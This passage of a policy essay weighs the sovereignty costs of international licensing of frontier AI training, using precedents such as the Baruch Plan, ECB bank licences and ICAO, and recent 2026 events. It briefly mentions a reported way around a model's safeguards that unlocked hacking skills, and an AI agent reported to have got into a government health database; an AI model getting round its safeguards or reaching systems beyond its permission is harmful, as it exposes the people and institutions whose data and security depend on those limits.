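In return, China would get a vote on rules that the United States can now make alone, and some assurance about what American laboratories are doing. It might also get easier access to chips. A limit on the most advanced models would slow the leader first, which favours a country that is catching up. But the regime could preserve the American lead if the authority gave licences more readily to developers with a long record of training large models safely, so China's government would have good reason to study the licensing criteria before anything else in the treaty.

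### An EU member state

France has a developer near the frontier, Mistral AI, but the country has already given up many of the powers in the table. Under the AI Act, the European Commission supervises providers of general-purpose models and can order them to restrict or withdraw a model. France helped write that law but could not repeal it alone.

France could not negotiate all of a licensing treaty alone. The EU's treaties generally give the EU the power to conclude international agreements that would affect common EU rules, so France would vote on much of the text in Brussels alongside the other member states. National security remains each state's responsibility, and the AI Act doesn't cover military AI, so a treaty that covered defence laboratories would take from France a power that the EU doesn't have.

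European judges might also object to the appeals system. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice blocked a draft agreement for the EU to join the European Convention on Human Rights, partly to protect its own final say over EU law. An AI tribunal whose rulings concerned the AI Act would face similar scrutiny.

For France, the extra cost of a global regime is fairly small and the gain could be large. A University of Portsmouth teaching text (2013) describes how EU states made this kind of trade, giving up some legal sovereignty to gain more control in practice through the EU's combined weight. The AI Act gives Europe influence over models that companies sell there, but much less over models that American or Chinese companies train and use internally. A development licence would apply to those internal models.

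### A state with no frontier developer

For a country like Ghana or Peru, the powers in the table are mostly theoretical because it has no frontier developers to license. It could join a global regime without any domestic company being refused a license.

Licensing would still have drawbacks for a state with no AI developers. Its hospitals might have to wait for a useful model because officials abroad considered the model unsafe, and its government could no longer offer looser rules to attract a developer later. If the regime restricted chips or imports, the state might also need a regulator it can't afford.

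Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, argues that such states will not accept binding rules unless they get access to the technology as part of the deal. Otherwise, the rules will look like an attempt by countries that already have frontier AI to keep others from getting it. Stauffacher wrote the paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, with help from Anthropic's Claude. His model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised help with peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. He warns that many poorer countries think the nuclear powers never properly kept that promise, so an AI version would have to offer funded help early, such as shared regional computing centres and support for adapting open models to local languages.

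A vote could be worth nearly as much to these states as the access. They currently have no formal say over whether someone trains a model that could harm their citizens, so even a weak vote in an international body would be an improvement. For the United States, the same vote would be a poor substitute for the control it has now.

### Conditions about safety and conditions about ethics

How much sovereignty states give up also depends on what the licence requires. Governments agree much more easily on avoiding catastrophe than on speech and rights, as existing treaties show. The United States, China, Russia and every EU member have joined the Biological Weapons Convention. But China signed the main treaty on civil and political rights in 1998 and has not ratified it. The United States ratified it in 1992 but refused to be bound by its article on hate speech and war propaganda, which it considered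 incompatible with free speech.

Suppose a global licence required models to avoid "harmful" political content. Chinese officials might apply the condition to criticism of the Communist Party, and German officials to Holocaust denial, which is a crime in Germany. In the United States the condition could be unconstitutional if courts decided that a model's output was protected speech, because a treaty can't override the First Amendment. Each government would fear that another's definition would prevail. In Abbott and Snidal's terms, this is also the deepest kind of intrusion, because it affects how a state treats its own citizens.

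A licence condition that bars models from helping novices make pathogens raises fewer of these problems, because a government loses very little by accepting a limit it would have wanted anyway. Stauffacher therefore proposes a narrow set of binding rules on loss of control and on biological, cyber and military misuse, and would leave content, data and most deployment rules to national governments.

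Safety still involves politics, though. Stauffacher's core includes military harm, and one government may plan to defend itself with a use of AI that another considers misuse. States also disagree about how much risk to accept for a given benefit. Even states that share an aim may not enforce it together. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection body, and talks on adding a verification system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

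Some scholars think a regime that covered only catastrophic risks would be too narrow. *Global Minds, Local Governance*, an essay on the *University of Illinois Law Review*'s website, accepts that countries need different rules in some fields. For example, a policing model built for the United States might be quite unsuitable in China or the EU. But the essay argues that international AI governance "must be firmly grounded in human rights law", and it lists anti-discrimination as an area where broad cooperation is possible.

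There is a good argument for this view. A model that helps a government track and jail its critics could pass every test for biological and cyber risk, and the government could then point out that an international body had licensed the model. Human rights are also more established in international law than the argument about cost implies, since more than 170 states have ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, whether or not they comply with it.

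The objection is a strong criticism of calling a model "safe and ethical" when nobody has examined its ethics, but a weaker reason to put ethics into the licence. If governments could license only models that met a common standard of fairness, they would probably either adopt a standard too vague to enforce or never finish negotiating. They could instead use rights to limit the licensing body, for example by requiring it to treat applicants equally and to keep its monitoring of data centres from becoming surveillance of their users. Individual states could still refuse a licensed model that broke their own laws on discrimination or privacy.

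### Is sharing a power the same as losing it?

Some lawyers would deny that states "give up" sovereignty when they join such a regime, and they can cite a 1923 judgment. In 1921, Germany refused to let a British steamship, the *Wimbledon*, through the Kiel Canal. The ship was carrying munitions to Poland, which had not yet made a final peace with Soviet Russia, and Germany said its neutrality required the refusal. But the Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal open to ships of all nations at peace with it.

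Germany argued that no state could sign away a right as important as its neutrality. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice, disagreed by nine votes to three and ordered Germany to pay damages. It wrote that "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty." A state that binds itself is using its sovereignty, much as an adult uses her freedom to sign a contract.

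Hathaway similarly argues that critics exaggerate the conflict between sovereignty and delegation because they overlook the state's consent, and that states often delegate to achieve things they could not achieve alone. A government cannot protect itself from a foreign laboratory's mistakes on its own, so joining a regime that provides this protection gives it more influence over its own future.

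In Krasner's terms, the judges upheld Germany's legal standing to make treaties, but they also said that such a treaty restricts how a state exercises its rights. A minister who asks what their country would give up under licensing is usually asking about this loss of freedom of action, and the country's consent does not reduce that loss.

Consent also gets weaker with time. Many of the voters living under a treaty in 2045 may have been children, or not yet born, when it took effect. They can tell their government to leave, so the terms of withdrawal matter a great deal. Consent can also be given under pressure. Germany's consent to the Versailles treaty was hardly free, because the victors had threatened to resume the war if it refused. A small state that joins a licensing regime to keep its supply of chips has more choice than Germany had in 1919, but perhaps less than the word "consent"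 suggests.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Another reply is that states are already exposed to other governments' decisions about AI, so a licensing regime would take away less freedom than it appears to. The clearest evidence is the US government's June 2026 export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and covered foreigners in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

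The letter gave no details of the national security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which would unlock some of the hacking skills of Mythos, the underlying model. The company considered the weakness minor. By its account, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, which other public models could also do. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake in that judgement, and without details from the letter, outsiders had little to check it against.

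Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some people saw the order as another attempt to punish Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's contract terms earlier in the year. Others thought the company had invited the order by describing Mythos as too dangerous to release broadly. Dean Ball, the analyst who favours private regulators, found it "cartoonish" that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would bar Britain from American models.

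The Commerce Department let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again in late June, DW reports. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped a licence requirement after Anthropic made several security commitments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

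For 19 days, a hospital in Nairobi or a bank in Lyon could not use Fable 5 because of a decision in Washington. Their governments had no vote on the decision and no right to appeal it. As Lutnick described it, the test for restoring the model was whether doing so suited the United States. Such a state keeps its Westphalian sovereignty, since no foreign official gave it an order, but it lacks control over a service that its people had started to rely on.

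This is good evidence that a state that stays out of a regime can still be affected by foreign decisions. It is weaker evidence for a global licence, because a licence allows a developer to release a model but doesn't require anyone to supply it. If an international body had licensed Fable 5 in May, the US government could still have imposed the same controls in June.

### Building AI at home instead

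Many governments have drawn a different lesson from their dependence on foreign companies and are investing in "sovereign AI". No foreign government could switch off a country's own models and data centres, and the country wouldn't need to share any powers to get that protection.

Stauffacher separates three aims that the phrase covers. Some states want control over their own computing infrastructure, some want to train frontier models at home, and some want to write their own rules for how people use AI. He considers the first aim largely compatible with international cooperation. He also reports a military reason for states to control their own infrastructure, which is that strikes on large data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict.

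Training frontier models at home is much harder to reconcile with a licence, since a government that has spent billions on a national champion won't want foreigners to have the power to refuse it permission. Most countries won't face this conflict, because they lack the money, electricity, chips and specialists. A national model also wouldn't protect anyone from an accident in another country's laboratory. If twenty more states built frontier models, such an accident could happen in twenty more places.

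A cheaper option is to adapt an open model. Switzerland has published the weights, data and training methods of its Apertus model, and Stauffacher thinks adaptation can deliver most of the benefits developing countries want. A ministry that ran an adapted open model on its own servers in June 2026 would have kept access to it throughout the Fable shutdown. But strict licensing might prevent developers from publishing the most capable models, which would make this form of independence less valuable. Stauffacher would set the threshold for binding rules at 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, combined with demonstrated frontier capabilities, so most open models would stay outside the regime, as would Halden's, at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

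In a treaty, members could promise to keep supplying each other with models above the threshold. A home government that wanted to cut other members off from a licensed model would have to give a safety reason, which the licensing body would review within, say, ten days. Washington could still have acted on the evening of 12 June, but it would have had to defend the decision before the end of the month. For a state with no frontier developer, this clause might be worth more than its vote. The United States would lose the power to decide alone who may use American models, a power it had just shown it was willing to use.

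## Have states handed over such powers before?

Governments have shared powers over banks, airlines, taxes and deep-sea mining, and in 1946 they negotiated over atomic energy. None of these powers is quite like the power to license frontier AI training, but the cases help to show what an AI regime might face. This section considers four questions about each: which power states shared, why they agreed, how well the arrangement worked, and what happened when a strong state objected.

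### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, who had served several American presidents, presented a US plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. The plan grew out of a State Department report that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had largely shaped, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. It proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would manage or own every dangerous atomic activity and have "power to control, inspect, and license all other atomic activities" (Baruch's speech, full text in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946)).

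Under Baruch's plan, licences would cover only the safer work, such as research reactors, radioactive tracers and some power generation. Only the Authority could make bomb material. For AI, the equivalent would be an international laboratory that built all the frontier models and licensed everyone below the frontier. Baruch chose this design because it made breaches easy to recognise, since anyone else found running a dangerous plant would be breaking the rules. Inspectors enforcing AI licences would have a harder job, because a licensed training run looks much the same as an unlicensed one.

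The United States made the offer less than a year after Hiroshima, when it had the only atomic bombs but expected others to build them within several years. Baruch wanted serious penalties for states that ran dangerous projects without a licence, and he insisted that no permanent member of the UN Security Council be able to veto them. He warned that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, leaving no time for long debates. In private, many delegates called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *International Faces to the Sun*.

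The commission adopted its report, including the veto ban, on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, argued that the plan violated the UN Charter, according to a New York Herald Tribune story in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union used its veto in 1948 to block a resolution approving the commission's work.

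The two sides also disagreed about who should move first. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once an adequate control system was working, so Soviet territory would have been open to foreign surveyors while the United States still had its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the weapons first, and later offered to start the ban and the controls at the same time, according to a parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand. Its original proposal would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing.

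The Baruch Plan might have failed even without the veto clause. Soviet documents suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. The Soviet Union already had its own bomb project and tested a weapon in 1949. A state that expects to catch up soon has little reason to let an outside body freeze its programme, whatever the voting rules.

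### Bank licences in the euro area

The European Central Bank (ECB) has the kind of power that Baruch's Authority never got. Since 4 November 2014, only the ECB has been able to grant banking licences in the euro area, whatever the bank's size.

A new bank in Lisbon still applies to Portugal's central bank, which checks whether it meets the conditions in national law. The central bank rejects the application itself if the bank fails, and otherwise sends the ECB a draft decision to grant the licence, under the procedure in Better Regulation's *Article 14 Authorisation* (2013). The ECB then has ten working days to object, which it can extend once, and if it doesn't object, the bank gets its licence. Either authority can therefore block the licence, but Portugal can't grant it alone. In practice the two work together from the start, according to the ECB's *Brexit* (2017), a guide for banks considering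 a move from London.

Withdrawing a bank's licence works in a similar way. A national authority that wants to do so sends the ECB a draft decision with its evidence, as Better Regulation's *Article 80 NCAs' proposal to withdraw an authorisation* (2014) sets out, and the ECB can also act on its own initiative. Who supervises a bank day to day depends on its size. Before the system started, The Irish Times' *ECB will have power to withdraw bank licences from November* reported that the ECB would directly supervise about 130 of the largest lenders and leave some 5,900 others to national supervisors.

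Euro-area governments agreed to common bank supervision during a crisis. By 2012, rescuing weak banks was straining government finances, which in turn weakened the banks that held government debt. Leaders decided that their joint rescue fund could put money directly into banks only after they had set up a common supervisor. A draft of the law from that year, on the Austrian Parliament's website, stated that national supervision made it hard for officials to agree on whether banks were sound.

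Germany was the strong state that objected, because it wanted to keep its many local savings banks under national supervision. The law giving the European Central Bank (ECB) its supervisory powers needed unanimity, so Germany could have blocked it. Germany got a compromise in which the ECB directly supervises mainly banks with more than €30 billion in assets, though even the smallest savings bank needs an ECB licence. A German state-owned development bank later went to court to escape direct ECB supervision and lost.

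The ECB has used its power to close banks, including Trasta Komercbanka in Latvia in 2016 and Versobank in Estonia in 2018. These were small banks in small countries, and national supervisors had asked for the closures. Nobody knows whether the ECB could take a licence from one of the largest French or German banks against its government's wishes. Such a case would be a much better guide to what might happen with an American AI developer.

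An AI treaty could copy this procedure, with Halden's national regulator doing the detailed work and an international body making the final decision. That would be a compromise between direct licensing and certified-state licensing, though the international body would see more of Halden's secrets than Trager and colleagues want. The ECB can also rely on common EU banking law and a court that every member already obeys, while a global body would start without either.

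### Mining outside the Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority (ISA) is the closest thing to a worldwide licensing body. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows a company to explore or mine the seabed beyond national waters only if it has a contract with the ISA. A member state must also sponsor the company and make sure it follows the rules. A technical commission of 41 members reviews each application and a council of 36 states decides, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

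States created the ISA before anyone had started commercial seabed mining. The seabed holds nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese, and poorer countries feared that the few states with the right technology would take them all. The 1982 convention calls these minerals the common heritage of humankind and requires members to share the benefits. Several rich countries disliked the terms, so a second agreement in 1994 softened them. Most of those countries then joined, but the US Senate has never approved the convention.

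The International Seabed Authority (ISA) had 31 exploration contracts in force at the end of January 2026, according to its *Status of contracts for exploration and related matters* (2026). China sponsors five of them, more than any other state. None of the 31 allows commercial mining, because the ISA still hasn't finished the rules for it that it has been working on since 2014. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that many contractors are exploring more slowly than planned and blame the missing rules. Money is another problem, since 49 members are at least two years behind with their contributions.

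The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose subsidiaries hold ISA contracts sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, decided not to wait and announced in March 2025 that it would seek American permission to mine in international waters. On 24 April, President Trump's *Executive Order 14285* (White House, 2025) directed officials to speed up licences and permits for "areas beyond national jurisdiction" under a 1980 US law. The company's American arm applied five days later.

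Reis de Carvalho (2025), the ISA's secretary-general, replied in her *Statement on the US Executive Order* that no state may mine the area alone, even if it never ratified the convention. She added that members have a duty not to recognise rights to minerals taken without the ISA's permission. If they all acted on this, the company would struggle to sell its metals outside the United States, but this is untested because nobody has mined the area yet.

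In January 2026 the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) adopted a rule that lets companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that The Metals Company's American arm applied the next day to mine 65,000 square kilometres, up from 25,000, including areas where the International Seabed Authority had given its sister companies exploration rights. Conservation groups sued on 30 September over NOAA's certification of an exploration application from the company, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

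On 9 November, The Metals Company said it expected NOAA to decide on the combined application by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). That decision is about certification, a step towards the permit (Boursorama, *Metals Company prévoit une décision de certification pour la demande consolidée*).

The ISA has so far struggled to punish the company. In July 2025 it opened an inquiry into whether the two subsidiaries had broken their contracts, and they took the dispute to an international tribunal. In July 2026 the tribunal let the inquiry continue but told the ISA to respect the subsidiaries' right to a fair process. The same month, the ISA's council gave the Nauru-sponsored subsidiary another five years of exclusive exploration rights, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends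 criticized exploration contract* (2026). Negotiations on the mining rules resume in March 2027.

There were decent legal reasons for keeping the extension separate from an unfinished inquiry, but the company now takes part in both systems. An AI developer could do the same, applying to an international body through one subsidiary while another asked a government outside the treaty for permission. The US government also argues that an authority that spends 12 years writing its rules is in effect refusing everyone, and an AI regime would eventually face the same argument.

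### How other countries punish a bad aviation regulator

In civil aviation, states kept the power to license. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets minimum standards. National authorities license pilots and airlines, and other members have to recognise a pilot's licence if it was issued under standards that met ICAO's minimum. Trager and colleagues modelled their plan for certifying states partly on this system.

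In 1944, 52 governments signed the convention that set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), because they expected a boom in international flights and needed common rules for them. They gave up fairly little. Its first article confirms that each state has complete sovereignty over its airspace, and a state that can't or won't follow a standard may notify ICAO of the difference instead. This flexibility makes it easier for strong states to join, but it would be much more dangerous in an AI treaty if it let a government opt out of the standard on containment.

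Since 1999 ICAO has audited how well states supervise their airlines. States have on average implemented close to 70% of what the auditors check, so the system tolerates many imperfect regulators. If the auditors find an immediate danger and the state doesn't fix it in time, ICAO publishes a "significant safety concern". ICAO can't ground the country's planes, but other governments can restrict its airlines in response.

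In 2015, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) issued a warning about Thailand after auditors found that its regulator had certified airlines without proper checks. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers. In December, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which makes its own assessments of foreign regulators, also downgraded Thailand. ICAO lifted its warning in 2017, after Thailand had re-examined its airlines, but the FAA did not restore Thailand's top rating until April 2025. For more than nine years, no Thai airline could start its own service to the United States, even if the airline itself was safe.

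Mexico lost its top US aviation safety rating from May 2021 to September 2023. Its airlines could keep their existing US flights but couldn't add new ones, and US airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican-operated flights under their own flight numbers. These restrictions penalized Mexican airlines for their regulator's failings, which gave the airlines a strong reason to lobby for better regulation.

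AI certification could use a similar penalty. A downgraded state's developers could keep selling their existing models abroad but not launch new ones. This would be easier to impose than revoking the state's certificate, and it would still be very expensive for a frontier developer.

The system is weaker against a large state that is willing to be isolated. After Western sanctions in 2022, Russia put hundreds of foreign-owned aircraft on its own register without the consent of the countries where they were registered. ICAO issued a safety warning, the EU banned 21 Russian airlines, and Russia lost its seat on ICAO's council. Russian airlines kept flying the planes at home and to countries that would still take them. Other countries could protect themselves by keeping the planes out, because most of the danger from an unsafe plane falls on people aboard or beneath it, but they couldn't protect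 themselves from an escaped AI model that way.

### The EU's powers over AI models

The EU's AI Act is the only one of the six cases that deals with AI. National authorities enforce it for most AI products, but 27 states have given the European Commission the exclusive power to supervise general-purpose models, which can be adapted to many tasks. The Commission has been able to fine the developers of these models since 2 August 2026.

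Halden's model would fall under the Act's strictest rules, because the Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP could pose a systemic risk. If Halden planned to sell the model in Europe, it would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model would exceed that threshold. It would also have to assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission could demand documents, test the model and, if necessary, order Halden to withdraw it.

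This is pooled enforcement, since 27 governments act through one office, but it is not a licence. Once Halden had notified the Commission and met its other duties, it could release the model without waiting for an answer. The EU could turn the Act into a deployment licence by requiring approval before release, and it already has an office to run the system.

Member states had ordinary reasons to agree. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made the subject urgent, and few national regulators could afford the experts needed to examine frontier models. Companies also preferred one set of rules to 27. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct. They won some concessions, including lighter duties for most open-source models, but the rules stayed binding. None of the three could have blocked the law alone, because the EU adopted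 it by majority vote.

Pressure has also come from outside the EU. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the Commission's voluntary code for following the Act, and President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. The most informative test will come when the Commission wants to fine a large American developer or withdraw its model from the market. The Commission has had the power to fine for only a few months, so it is too early to judge how it will use that power under such pressure.

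### A tax deal without the United States

The global minimum tax shows what can happen when a powerful state leaves a deal after agreeing to it. In October 2021, 136 countries and territories agreed through the OECD that large multinational companies should pay at least 15% tax on their profits wherever they earn them. Governments were short of money after the pandemic, and for years they had been undercutting one another's tax rates to attract companies. Each state still had to pass its own law, and no international body collects the tax.

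States have shared the power to tax by agreeing on a minimum rate that other countries can enforce. Suppose a company earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. It pays $5 million there and, ignoring some deductions, owes another $10 million to reach the 15% minimum. The low-tax country can collect the $10 million itself. If it doesn't, the company's home country can, and if the home country doesn't either, other countries where the company operates can each collect a share. The low-tax country therefore gains little by staying out, because another country will collect the money. This sort of penalty can make joining worthwhile in a race between states.

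More than 50 jurisdictions, including most EU members, have passed laws to implement the global minimum corporate tax. In 2024 the OECD estimated that the tax would raise an extra $155–192 billion a year worldwide. But the US Congress never adopted the rules, although the Biden administration had helped to negotiate them.

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump declared that the global tax deal had no force in the United States. Republicans in Congress then proposed extra taxes on investors from countries that used its rules against American companies. In June the other G7 governments agreed to exempt American groups from the rules that let foreign governments tax those groups' profits in third countries, and Congress dropped the proposal. In January 2026 the wider group of 147 countries and territories accepted the exemption.

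Much of the tax remains. The low-tax country in the example can still collect the $10 million, even from an American company. If it doesn't, no other foreign government can collect it under the deal, and the company faces only America's minimum tax on foreign profits, which works differently. A French company in the same position gets no exemption.

This is a warning for any AI regime that relies on trade penalties to bring in reluctant states. The penalty was well designed and already law in other countries, but their governments gave way when the largest economy threatened a bigger penalty. The United States could make the same threat against a market-access club that excluded unlicensed American models.

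### Which conditions went with success?

The table compares the cases on four conditions that might help states to share a power. Some of the entries are matters of judgement.

| Case | Prior crisis | Existing union | Shared market | Important holdouts | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Yes, the atomic bombings | No, only the new UN | No | Soviet Union | Never began |
| ECB bank licences | Yes, the euro crisis | Yes | Yes | None in the euro area | Works |
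| Seabed Authority | No | No | Hardly, as nobody mines yet | United States | Explores, but has no mining rules |
| ICAO | Partly, the war | No | Yes | Soviet Union until 1970 | Mostly works |
| EU AI Act | Partly, the shock of ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | None in the EU | In force, largely untested |
| Minimum tax | Yes, strained budgets | Loosely, through the OECD | Partly | United States | Survives with a large exemption |
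| Global AI licence | Partly, the 2026 breaches | Only within the EU | Partly | United States and China so far | A proposal |

A crisis alone is not enough to make states hand over such powers. The Baruch Plan failed even though it followed the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A crisis probably helps most when states already have institutions that can take on the new power, as the euro area did in 2012.

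A shared market seems more useful, because members can punish a state or company by shutting it out. The ECB, ICAO and the AI Act all benefit from this. The ECB could go further because it belongs to a union that had spent decades building common laws and courts. It is the only one of the six with a working power to grant and withdraw licences even if its members object.

The effect of holdouts depends on what they can do from outside. ICAO managed without the Soviet Union for 26 years because Soviet planes that stayed in Soviet airspace posed little danger to other countries. The United States can do much more damage to the seabed regime, since it can authorise the mining that the ISA exists to control. Frontier AI looks more like seabed mining or nuclear weapons than aviation, because one powerful outsider could cause the harm that everyone else had joined to prevent.

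Six cases can't prove a rule, especially when they were chosen for their apparent relevance to AI. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, and these cases cover at most six of them. Two of the cases come from the EU and share most of its advantages, so they hardly count as independent evidence. Existing trust may also explain the pattern, since states that trust one another are more likely both to form a union and to share a new power. Choosing other cases, such as nuclear safeguards or the ban on chemical weapons, would change the findings somewhat.

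With that caution, AI meets some of these conditions, but only in part. The breaches of 2026 alarmed governments but caused far smaller losses than the euro crisis. Companies sell AI models across borders, but American and Chinese developers work in partly separate markets, so exclusion would hurt some of them much less than it hurt Thai airlines. The EU has the laws, courts and office that a licensing system would need, but most frontier developers are based outside it.

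## Would the states that matter agree?

A global licence would depend most on the United States and China, because most frontier developers are based there. Neither government has proposed one, although governments talk about AI far more than they used to. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an article from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports that 128 of 194 speakers raised AI at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, compared with five delegations four years earlier.

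### Twenty countries and an institution to explore

The 20 countries that asked UN members in September to explore a new institution have gone further than most governments. Their full text, dated 21 September, is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It has three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
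- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing bodies and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The first request sounds closest to a licence, but the signatories addressed it to companies and named no authority that could make the testing mandatory. They also didn't say what should happen to a model that fails the tests.

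The institution in the third request would act too late to do what a development licence does. If Halden, the hypothetical developer, trained a model that crossed one of the thresholds, the institution would call a meeting of states only after the model existed, and the states might not agree to act. "Enable verification" could mean either sending inspectors or just giving technical help to governments that want to check one another.

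Governments as different as those of Germany, Kazakhstan, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates probably found the text easier to sign because of this vagueness. They would find it much harder to agree on who could refuse a developer permission.

Press reports disagree about how many countries signed the declaration. The official list has 22 names but covers only 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries and the Commission, while Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, refers to a 22-country declaration. Mills also describes the proposed institution as modelled on the IAEA, which the declaration never mentions.

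The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India are not on the list, although it remains open to other leaders. France's absence is odd, because it was about to chair a Security Council debate on the same subject and launched its own declaration in Paris seven weeks later, though it may have preferred to lead. Stanciuc reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. He may not have wanted to begin by signing a text that Washington dislikes, though he did not give that as his reason.

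### The American refusal

On 23 September, France used its presidency of the Security Council to bring ministers together for what the Center on International Cooperation describes as the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. French officials argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to get. That argument could bring AI within the Council's binding powers, but the United States could veto such a step, and its representative left little doubt that it would.

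Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control superintelligence, the Trump administration's preferred word for AI. "A prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator," he said, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. He argued that the American people's representatives should make the rules for Americans, and that other countries should make their own. He also thought the government was already doing enough by testing new models with the companies, coordinating repairs to security flaws and relying on existing law.

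The argument about representation is the stronger of the two. American voters can remove a Congress that regulates AI badly, but not the staff of an international licensing office. People in other countries can't remove Congress either. On the day Kratsios spoke, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Whatever laws Australia passes, it will have little control over how an American company tests its models in America.

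Kratsios's position rules out direct licensing and any outside body that certifies American regulation. In principle it leaves room for a national licence, but he also spoke of "permissionless innovation", which conflicts with requiring one. The administration has not followed that principle consistently. In June it cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models and then set terms for their return. It seems willing to let American officials, but not foreign ones, decide on a model.

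Donald Trump repeated the refusal at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November. He opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, which he called "almost completely good", according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). His term ends in January 2029. A successor might be keener on a treaty, but would still need the Senate's approval.

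### What does China support?

Chinese officials are much more positive about international rules. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight of AI within the UN. At a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi Jinping called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

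At the Security Council, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, mostly discussed who benefits from AI. He accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to keep their technological lead, and warned that rival technology blocs would produce incompatible standards and endanger global security. He wanted more open-source cooperation and said that technology giants should accept legal regulation and public oversight, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

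China has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Mills describes as a platform for coordinating policy and building capacity, particularly in poorer countries. In October, China released a "Xiong'an Vision" that calls for UN-centred rules and a bigger role for developing countries in writing them. The proposed organisation could train regulators and help governments agree on technical terms, but on Mills's description it would not issue licences.

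It is hard to know how much China would accept if it were offered a real licensing treaty. China risks very little by supporting a UN role today, because the UN's work on AI creates no binding duties and the United States would block anything stronger. It can look cooperative without deciding whether to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories. Its enthusiasm for open models also conflicts with the stricter licensing proposals.

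Still, it is at least possible to negotiate with China about a global regulator. American officials reject the principle of one, so nobody can negotiate its details with them.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

In late September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

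In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US-China AI dialogue would let each side warn the other quickly about serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange good practice on "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from Russian state media. This exchange could help a future licensing regime, because the two governments would find it easier to trust each other's approvals if their testers used similar methods.

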